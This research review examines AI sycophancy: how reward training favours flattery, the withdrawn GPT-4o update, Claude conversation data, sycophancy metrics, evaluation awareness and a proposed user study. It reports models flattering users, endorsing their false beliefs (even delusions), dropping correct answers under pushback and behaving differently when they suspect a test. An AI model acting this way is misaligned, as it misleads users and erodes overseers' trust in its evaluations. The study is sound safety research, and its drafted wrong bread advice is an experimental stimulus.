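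The style in this study included empathy, informal language and validation, so we cannot tell how much of the harm, if any, came from compliments. But the study casts doubt on the worked example's assumption that the praise in a reply and the accuracy of its advice are independent at the start. Suppose an assistant in a flattering style is right 73% of the time instead of 80%, and raters catch 60% of errors in either style. The plain style scores 0.88 on average and the flattering one 1.14. Raters would push the assistant towards the less accurate style even though flattery doesn't make them worse at catching errors, because the 0.3 points added for praise outweigh the 0.04 points lost through extra errors.

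### Where assistants put their praise

None of these training experiments compared how often right and wrong answers came with praise, so the third claim remains untested. Vennemeyer and colleagues offer a hint about finished models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% for economics and 0.3% for chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 67.7%.

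The likelier explanation is that a moral argument gives the assistant something to admire in what the user wrote, which an answer to a chemistry question mostly does not. It is also possible that assistants give more praise where nobody can prove them wrong. The figures also concern the quality of the user's writing, whereas the third claim is about the quality of the assistant's own answer. If anything, they are mildly reassuring about factual advice, because an assistant that seldom flatters users about chemistry has few chances to lead them to accept a chemical error that way.

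### Penalties and their side effects

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0, \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

They did not test this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when a reply only implies that it agrees. Compliments are probably easier to detect.

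A penalty on praise would have another weakness. In the worked example, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.31 points per compliment, which keeps praise at 20% of all replies, the same as before training. But the penalty is the same for right and wrong advice, so praise still raises the score of wrong advice by 0.1 points more than that of right advice. After training, 23.1% of wrong answers come with praise, compared with 19.8% of right ones, a difference that a company would miss if it only counted compliments.

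Penalising one bias can also push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long replies, a common remedy for reward models that favour length. The replies became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

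Penalising compliments might lead a model to seek approval in other ways. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured confident replies, so a model penalised for saying "What a smart question!" might instead sound surer of false claims, such as that reheating makes rice safe. That could easily mislead more people than the compliment did. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens when praise is penalised, and most developers wouldn't notice if it did. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another feature of the replies.

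They also prove that better scores on a fixed set of test replies cannot settle the matter, even if the scores are perfectly accurate, because a trained model writes replies unlike those in the test set. Developers need to examine what the model writes after training and track several biases along with correctness. If they penalize praise, they would need to measure agreement, confidence and errors as well as compliments.

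When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began discouraging people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in one setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

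Helping raters catch errors looks like a more promising way to prevent wrong advice than penalising praise. If the raters in the worked example caught 90% of errors, whether or not the reply included a compliment, errors would fall to 4.0% of replies, compared with 7.3% under the 0.31-point penalty on praise. Praise would still rise to 31.3%. In the experiments on passage questions, accuracy also rose sharply once the model and the reward model both had access to the text. Wen and colleagues likewise found that models trained on a reward for actual correctness misled evaluators far less often. A company can give its paid annotators sources and time to check them, but it has no such control over how ordinary users rate replies.

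## Evidence from assistants in public use

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company published two unusually detailed accounts of how this happened. A later study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude gives some idea of what people do after an assistant tells them what they want to hear. Neither the accounts nor the study measured whether praise made anyone accept an error.

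### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's second account, from 2 May, adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

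OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

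A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs-up signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid reply leads by

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

The candid reply still scores 0.06 points higher at a weight of 0.3, but 0.02 points lower at 0.4. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favours, even though neither signal's ranking of the replies has changed.

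Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but their testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and decided to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

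The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If training on those ratings makes a model more flattering, the change will look like an improvement in a test based on the same ratings. The testers' vague discomfort was the only warning that didn't depend on what users liked.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

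The episode is decent evidence that user approval can favour flattery in a product with 500 million weekly users. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports what happened when the company removed that signal alone. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence on that point because it varied only the weight given to approval.

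The accounts also contain no figures on wrong answers or on how many users accepted them, so they don't show whether the withdrawn model misled people more than its predecessor did or only annoyed them. Even if OpenAI had counted the wrong answers users accepted, a rise could have come from the model agreeing with users more rather than from its compliments.

### Sycophancy in Claude conversations

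Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because in most cases they couldn't tell whether any harm had followed.

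To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded those where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, or had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

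The table combines these results with ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. "Average" means the thumbs-up rate for that whole sample.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
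| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but mild ones turned up in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. If the same holds for other assistants, someone asking whether their partner is manipulative runs more risk than someone asking for help with software.

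Most of the errors also seem to have been users' own claims that Claude endorsed. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, and outright invention was rare. In the worst cases, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", or it assured people that they were prophets or had supernatural abilities. Those assurances were very flattering, but Claude was also agreeing with something the user had already said, so these cases can't show what the flattery added.

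The rating scale also helps explain why sycophancy looks so prominent. It lists "AI is sycophantic" under mild potential for distorting beliefs, and validating questionable beliefs under the higher levels. A sycophantic reply could therefore receive a high rating whether or not it persuaded anyone.

### Acting on the advice and regretting it

Opus flagged signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the sampled conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). People in the first group told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and most still held the beliefs. Some appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. People in the second group had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it, and the researchers' summaries include the phrase "I should have listened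 to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may never tell Claude. That seems right for regret, but a person who says "you've opened my eyes" may be talking about something true, and the researchers usually had only the conversation to judge from.

The ratings fit this pattern. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, which makes sense if they hadn't noticed the mistake. The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative than they look, because regret was one of the signs Opus looked for, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Users seem to give a thumbs-down when an error has already caused visible trouble, but not when they still believe it. The errors they still believe matter more for training, because a company that trains on such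 ratings would be rewarding them.

The ratings have other limitations. Few people rate conversations, and Anthropic warns that those who do may be unusual and may pick conversations that stood out. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have given a thumbs-up for something else in it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select from the answers. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. So the reward model didn't favour disempowering replies, as the users who gave ratings appeared to, but it didn't select against them either. The prompts were artificial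 and the AI grader was inconsistent, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Why conversation records can't isolate praise

If a company labelled every compliment in its records and found that users who got compliments followed more wrong advice, the compliments might not be the cause. For example, suppose an assistant gives one piece of wrong advice to each of 100 users who are fans of it and 100 who are sceptics. The fans chat openly about their plans, which gives the assistant more to praise, so it compliments 80 fans and only 20 sceptics. Fans follow the advice 60% of the time and sceptics 20%, whether or not they are praised.

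| | Praised | Followed the advice | Not praised | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Sceptics | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

Suppose that praise has no effect on anyone, but users who like an assistant both receive more praise and follow more of its advice. The records could then show that praised users followed wrong advice 52% of the time and other users 28% of the time. A company could correct for this by comparing only users who like the assistant, but it is hard to tell from a transcript who they are. Accepting advice can also lead to praise, as when a user writes "OK, I'll do that" and the assistant replies "Great decision!"

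Records also seldom show whether the advice was right. In the Claude study, the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was what someone else was thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a user that her boyfriend is "clearly a narcissist", the claim is overconfident but could still be true. The correct answer to the rice question is easy to establish, but it is hard to observe what the user did. The conversation might end with "Thanks!", and the company would not learn where the user kept the rice overnight.

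Labelling errors add to these problems, especially for rare events. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one step of human ratings, but that includes moderate cases rated as severe. Anthropic reports moderate potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 245 conversations. If that were the true rate and Opus rated a tenth of those cases as severe, the errors would come to about 1 in 2,450 conversations, or roughly half of all the cases it rated as severe. The first screening also erred in the other direction, missing about a tenth of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. The study's narrow confidence intervals reflect only the sample size, not either kind of error.

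### How much current assistants flatter

Developers publish sycophancy scores for some new models, but readers can learn little from them about how often the models flatter people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a single score for "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" and a separate score for warmth. An AI investigator played users in simulated situations in about 4,100 test sessions with each model, and another AI graded the results. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

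That score is an average over very different sessions, including many in which the simulated user wanted help with something harmful and compliments were unlikely to come up. Anthropic says that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The score also combines praise with agreement, so a model that stopped endorsing mistakes but still called every question smart would appear to have improved. Vennemeyer and colleagues were able to change either behaviour while leaving the other nearly unchanged, so this could easily happen.

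Reducing sycophancy may worsen an assistant's tone. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. Mythos 5.1 was likewise less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a wet blanket. Two releases are too few to establish a trade-off. But people in several experiments disliked a disapproving chatbot, so a developer that watches user ratings will feel some pressure to move back towards flattery.

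Better scores also don't guarantee that the public encounters less sycophancy. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a research log that quotes the company's figures, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Yet in the conversations that users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had started confiding more in Claude or different people had started giving ratings.

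Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of internal activity suggested that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test, and letting this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit sessions, compared with 35% for the older Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little information about how this changes the model's behaviour, so the sycophancy scores could be too low by an unknown amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised in September, similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

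The independent measurements by Vennemeyer and colleagues are more informative about praise alone than a combined score. Excessive praise was much more common in replies about moral reasoning than in replies about chemistry, so an assistant's overall rate would depend mostly on what its users ask about. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these measurements may already be out of date.

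## Outcome measures for a user study

A study of flattery has to record whether users accept wrong advice, but that result is hard to interpret without also measuring trust and how much users check the advice. A compliment could raise trust but lower acceptance, or raise acceptance without affecting checking.

### Acceptance and discrimination

The acceptance rate is the proportion of advice that users follow. The rate for wrong advice is the most direct measure of over-reliance, but a rise in it could mean either that users have become worse at telling right advice from wrong or that they are more willing to accept any advice.

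Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that right advice seems more believable than wrong advice on average, with some overlap, and that users accept whatever seems believable enough. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with two formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the acceptance rate for right advice, $F$ is the rate for wrong advice, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Discrimination, $d'$, is zero if users accept right and wrong advice equally often. Readiness to accept, $c$, is negative when users lean towards accepting. The table uses made-up rates to compare plain advice with two possible effects of praise.

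| | $H$ | $F$ | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 80% | 40% | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Praise raises both rates | 87% | 52% | 1.13 | 0.05 | 1.08 | −0.59 |
| Praise raises only the rate for wrong advice | 80% | 52% | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.79 | −0.45 |

If praise raises both rates, $d'$ stays near 1.1 and users are simply readier to accept advice. If it raises only the rate for wrong advice, $d'$ falls to about 0.8. (Readiness rises there too, so a change in $c$ doesn't rule out worse discrimination.)

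The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice can mislead, as in the warm chatbot experiment. When praise raises both rates, the difference shrinks from 40 points to 35, although $d'$ hardly changes. However, $d'$ relies on the assumption that believability is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong advice, and two acceptance rates aren't enough to test this.

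$d'$ also becomes infinite if someone accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong advice. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It avoids infinite scores by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Someone who accepts all three right answers and one of three wrong ones then has rates of 3.5/4 and 1.5/4, and a $d'$ of about 1.5. With only three answers of each kind, the highest possible score is 2.3, so individual scores are crude.

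### The break-even point

Users can end up worse off even if their discrimination doesn't change. Let $q$ be the share of advice that is wrong. If praise raises acceptance from 80% to 87% for right advice and from 40% to 52% for wrong advice, the gains and losses balance when

$$0.07(1-q) = 0.12q, \qquad q = \frac{0.07}{0.19} \approx 0.37$$

Users therefore gain overall from praise unless more than about 37% of the advice is wrong. If praise raises acceptance of wrong advice but not of correct advice, it leaves users worse off with any assistant that makes mistakes.

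The 37% figure assumes that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right answer does good. But someone who wrongly believes an assistant that says leftovers are safe could get ill, while someone who wrongly doubts it wastes a meal. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice finds the right answer, which is often untrue when there are several options. If only a third of those users do, the break-even point rises to 64%.

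### Users who already have an answer

Acceptance rates can reflect what people already knew. Someone who gets 80% of two-option questions right and ignores the assistant will match 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. That gives a $d'$ of 1.68, which comes entirely from the person's knowledge of the subject.

Berger and colleagues follow Guo and colleagues in counting only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of these cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages imply a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to accept it. The AI was right more often than they were in these cases, so a compliment that made them slightly more willing to accept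 its advice would probably have improved their answers.

Better-informed users have less to gain from advice, because they need it less often. Someone who answers 80% of questions correctly without advice needs it for only a fifth of them. On two-option questions, the rises of 7 and 12 points do that person more harm than good once more than about 13% of the advice is wrong.

Some datasets had no first answers, so Berger and colleagues estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not:

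$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the share of people whose answer matches the advice after they see it, and $m_0$ is the share whose answer would match without it. Suppose 30% of people would leave cooked rice on the counter without any advice, and 58% do so after an assistant recommends it. Out of every 100 people, 70 would have done something else, and the advice changed what 28 of them did, or 40%. This version suits introduced errors because participants don't have to give an answer before seeing the advice. Berger and colleagues set negative values to zero, but a study of flattery should keep them because they could show that praise made people less likely to follow the advice.

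People also sometimes change their answers by guessing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. They estimate the probability of switching by luck as $(1-k)/2$, where $k$ is the person's confidence from 0 to 1. Someone with a confidence of 0.2 would switch 40% of the time even if the adviser had no influence.

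Across their four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with an adviser's success. This is one of the more suggestive findings on whether praise persuades, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random. Advisers may have complimented people who were already starting to agree ("Exactly, great thinking!"), so the praise could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. Success also included persuading people of right answers, so the association doesn't show that flattery led people to accept wrong advice.

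### Following right advice and overriding wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show why a study should report results for right and wrong advice separately. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the rest also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

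| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Decided correctly | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| $d'$, calculated from these rates | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Judged by correct decisions alone, the separate verdicts seem to have helped slightly, though the gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). But participants caught fewer of the AI's errors, and their ability to tell its right advice from its wrong advice (discrimination) stayed the same. They did better only because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. If it had been wrong more than about 45% of the time, the same changes would have made their decisions worse.

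Mishra and colleagues also tested directly whether the separate verdicts affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, and found no sign that they did (*p* = 0.91).

The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. In those cases, participants followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right. Praise is equally uninformative, so it could have a similar effect, although a compliment such as "What a smart question!" doesn't look like evidence the way two matching verdicts do.

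Raw counts of overrides can be misleading when participants see more right advice than wrong. In this case they saw three times as much. They overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But overrides of right advice made up 20.8% of all decisions and overrides of wrong advice only 9.7%, which makes participants look worse than chance.

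### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a study can use the weight of advice, as Gino and Schweitzer did. This version also records whether people move towards the advice or away from it:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a bicycle is worth £240, its owner thinks it is worth £250, and an assistant wrongly says £400. After plain advice, the owner settles on £310, moving £60 of the £150 towards the assistant's figure, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. After the same advice with a compliment, the owner settles on £340, a weight of 0.6. The owner's error was £10 before the advice, and it rises to £70 with plain advice or £100 with the compliment.

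A higher weight can also mean a smaller error. If the owner had started at £300 and the assistant had correctly said £240, a weight of 0.6 would have reduced the error from £60 to £24. A study therefore also needs to measure the absolute error, $|\text{final} - \text{correct}|$, which Conlon and Schwardmann used for tasks with right answers. Checking only whether the final answer is close to the advice is not enough because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, the person may have started close to it.

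Many studies ignore whether an answer moves toward the advice or away from it. If gushing praise makes the owner suspicious enough to drop from £250 to £190, the formula gives −0.4. Gino and Schweitzer's version takes absolute values, so it gives 0.4, the same as for an owner who moved up to £310, and would count a backlash against flattery as acceptance. *Belief Revision and Delusions* treats the weight as well defined only if the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, but excluding other answers would also hide the backlash.

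The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns. If the assistant says £255 and the owner moves from £250 to £265, the weight is 3. Researchers commonly reduce values above 1 to 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* does. If the advice equals the first answer, the weight is undefined.

Praise could raise the average weight users give to advice by getting more people to change their answers or by making the same people change them more, and the average alone doesn't show which happened. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the average was 0.41 for everyone but 0.51 for those who changed their portfolios at all.

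*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. One compliment is unlikely to make a bigger difference than these 16 percentage points.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that is studying how much weight people give to sycophantic advice. The researchers distinguish verbal sycophancy, such as flattery and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's belief. Because numerical sycophancy changes the advice itself, a study that uses this measure to isolate the effect of praise must keep the assistant's number the same with and without praise.

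### Scrutiny

The simplest measure of scrutiny is the share of answers for which a user opens another source, though the pages they open may not help them check the answer. The browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used recorded the address of each page but not what people read there, and it let them delete addresses from the record. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers, while opening more AI sources did.

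A better measure compares checking of wrong advice with checking of right advice:

$$\text{targeting} = \Pr[\text{check} \mid \text{wrong}] - \Pr[\text{check} \mid \text{right}]$$

If users check 50% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the difference is 20 points. If praise lowers both rates by 20 points, the difference stays the same, so users check less often but are just as good at choosing which answers to check. Yazan and colleagues found no sign that participants chose well, since they were about equally likely to open an ordinary web page whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

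Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because someone who takes a minute may be thinking hard or may be distracted. Reading a ten-word compliment also takes two or three seconds, so researchers should compare time spent after the advice appears. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, which discourages careless answers but also hides how quickly people would have accepted the advice.

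Follow-up messages give a more direct view of doubt. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI model to classify users' replies to assistants in 489,283 exchanges. Among replies to something checkable, they calculated

$$\text{scrutiny rate} = \frac{\text{checking} + \text{challenging}}{\text{checking} + \text{challenging} + \text{accepting}}$$

Asking "What is your source?" counts as checking, and replying "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging. The rate was 28.7%, but "accepting" meant only carrying on without a visible check or challenge, so it included people who looked the answer up elsewhere or privately disbelieved the advice. A follow-up question can also change the advice. Yao and colleagues found that trained models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user asks "Are you sure?", so an experiment that allows conversation must record both the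 assistant's first answer and its last.

Researchers can also ask users to flag errors and measure the share of wrong answers they flag. The study also needs the share of right answers flagged, because a user who flags 6 out of 10 of each isn't distinguishing between them. Asking users to look for errors is likely to make them more suspicious, which could hide an effect of flattery. Asking at the end avoids this but relies on memory.

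### Confidence

A user may keep their own answer but become less sure of it, which an acceptance rate would miss. Jones and colleagues score confidence from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to 100 (certain of the adviser's answer) and calculate

$$\text{confidence change} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{2}$$

If someone still believes that rice belongs in the fridge but their confidence falls from 80% to 20%, their score moves from −80 to −20, a change of 60 towards the wrong advice. They will still put the rice in the fridge, but another reassuring reply might change their mind.

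Users can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after talking to the AI, while the share of right answers fell from 51% to 47%. Zero confidence on their scale means a 50% chance of being right, so a confidence of $k$ implies a $(1+k)/2$ chance. Subtracting the actual share of right answers from this implied chance gives a measure of overconfidence, which rose from about 10 percentage points to 41.

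A study of praise also needs to measure confidence in an answer separately from confidence in oneself. A user told "You clearly know your way around a kitchen" might feel like a better cook without becoming surer of their answer about cooking rice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people took more advice when they were less confident in their own estimates and when they trusted the adviser more. If praise raises both self-confidence and trust, the two effects could cancel out and leave acceptance unchanged.

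### Why trust ratings are not enough

Researchers usually measure trust by averaging people's agreement with statements such as "I can rely on this assistant" on a seven-point scale. These ratings can help explain why acceptance changed, but they are a poor substitute for measuring acceptance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, so it accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. If praise raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, the added trust would raise acceptance by only about 0.13 standard deviations, even if the whole correlation were causal. Praise could also make users more confident in their own judgment, which could easily outweigh that increase.

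People also follow advice from assistants they rate poorly. In one group in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and students learned the right answer each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer to the last question. But each student had been unsure about that question, and the researchers' formula puts switching by luck at about 40% on average, which weakens the contrast between the ratings and the behavior. In a later experiment, on a question people had been confident about, only 21% followed an assistant with the same record. How sure people are of their own answer seems to strongly affect whether they follow advice, and a trust rating doesn't measure it.

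Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also relied heavily on AI while doubting its competence, partly because they found it socially easier to approach than a human expert. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it. A compliment might make an assistant even easier to approach, and so increase reliance on it without increasing trust.

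Ratings can go up for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may highly trust a system that agrees with them even if they haven't assessed its advice. After a compliment, a user may also rate the assistant higher out of politeness or good mood, but still not follow its advice.

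## Designing the user study

Experiments with AI advisers by Jones and colleagues give the most direct hint that flattery persuades people. When an adviser's first message contained flattery, the odds that the person ended up adopting its answer were about 2.5 times as high. An adviser that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would, at those odds, succeed about 79% of the time. Looking only at first messages makes it less likely that the flattery went to people who were already being persuaded, and the researchers also controlled for how long and how argumentative each person's opening message was. But the flattery still depended on what people wrote, and people who sound friendly or unsure may attract more of it and also be easier to persuade.

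Researchers could rule this out by deciding at random who gets a compliment. Suppose they recruit 2,400 adults for a study of this kind.

### The replies

Bread is a safer topic for the study than cooked rice, because a participant who followed wrong advice about rice at home might fall ill. Participants read that they have bought a fresh loaf, want it to stay soft until the day after tomorrow, and can keep it in the fridge or in a bread bin. They then ask the assistant about it in their own words. The right answer is the bread bin, because starch hardens faster at fridge temperature. Plenty of people would guess the fridge, and the mistake would only leave them with a slightly stale loaf.

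The researchers write two pieces of advice of similar length, one right and one wrong, each with a reason. The right one is "Keep it in the bread bin. A fridge makes the starch harden sooner, so the loaf goes stale faster." The table shows the wrong one and the sentences added to it for different participants.

| Version | Reply containing the wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Plain | Keep it in the fridge. The cold stops the starch from hardening, so the loaf stays soft for longer. |
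| Friendly, no praise | I'm happy to help with this! Keep it in the fridge. The cold stops the starch from hardening, so the loaf stays soft for longer. |
| Praise of the question | What a smart question! Keep it in the fridge. The cold stops the starch from hardening, so the loaf stays soft for longer. |
| Praise of the user's ability | You clearly know your way around a kitchen! Keep it in the fridge. The cold stops the starch from hardening, so the loaf stays soft for longer. |
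| Praise of the question, placed after the advice | Keep it in the fridge. The cold stops the starch from hardening, so the loaf stays soft for longer. What a smart question! |

The advice is word for word the same in every row, so any difference in acceptance must come from the added sentence. The friendly version is there because a compliment also makes a reply warmer and longer. If the flattering and friendly versions raise acceptance equally, the flattery itself adds nothing. This comparison works only if people find the two versions about equally warm, so the researchers should have people outside the study rate them beforehand and rewrite the friendly sentence if it is rated less warm.

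The study should test praise of the question and praise of the user's ability in separate groups, because only praise of ability gives people much reason to trust their own judgement over the assistant's. Whether the praise comes before or after the advice also matters, if Briñol and colleagues' results on timing carry over. Those results depended on how convincing the message was, so the researchers should have people who never see the praise rate how convincing each piece of advice is.

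Each added sentence can appear in two positions, so the four versions make seven groups of 300. The remaining 300 people answer without an assistant, which shows how many would have chosen the fridge anyway. Each participant sees one version throughout, since a compliment on one question could make the assistant more likable on the next. The wording changes between questions because repeating "What a smart question!" twelve times would seem like a software fault.

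Fixed replies also avoid technical failures. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, first connected participants to a live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, and then switched to prerecorded replies. But one fixed reply probably persuades less than a conversation. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people adopted the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a one-line hint. The bread replies at least give a reason, which the hints did not.

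### Keeping agreement separate

In the main study, the assistant gives its advice before participants state a view, so it has no stated opinion to agree with. Some participants will privately favour the fridge, but random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups.

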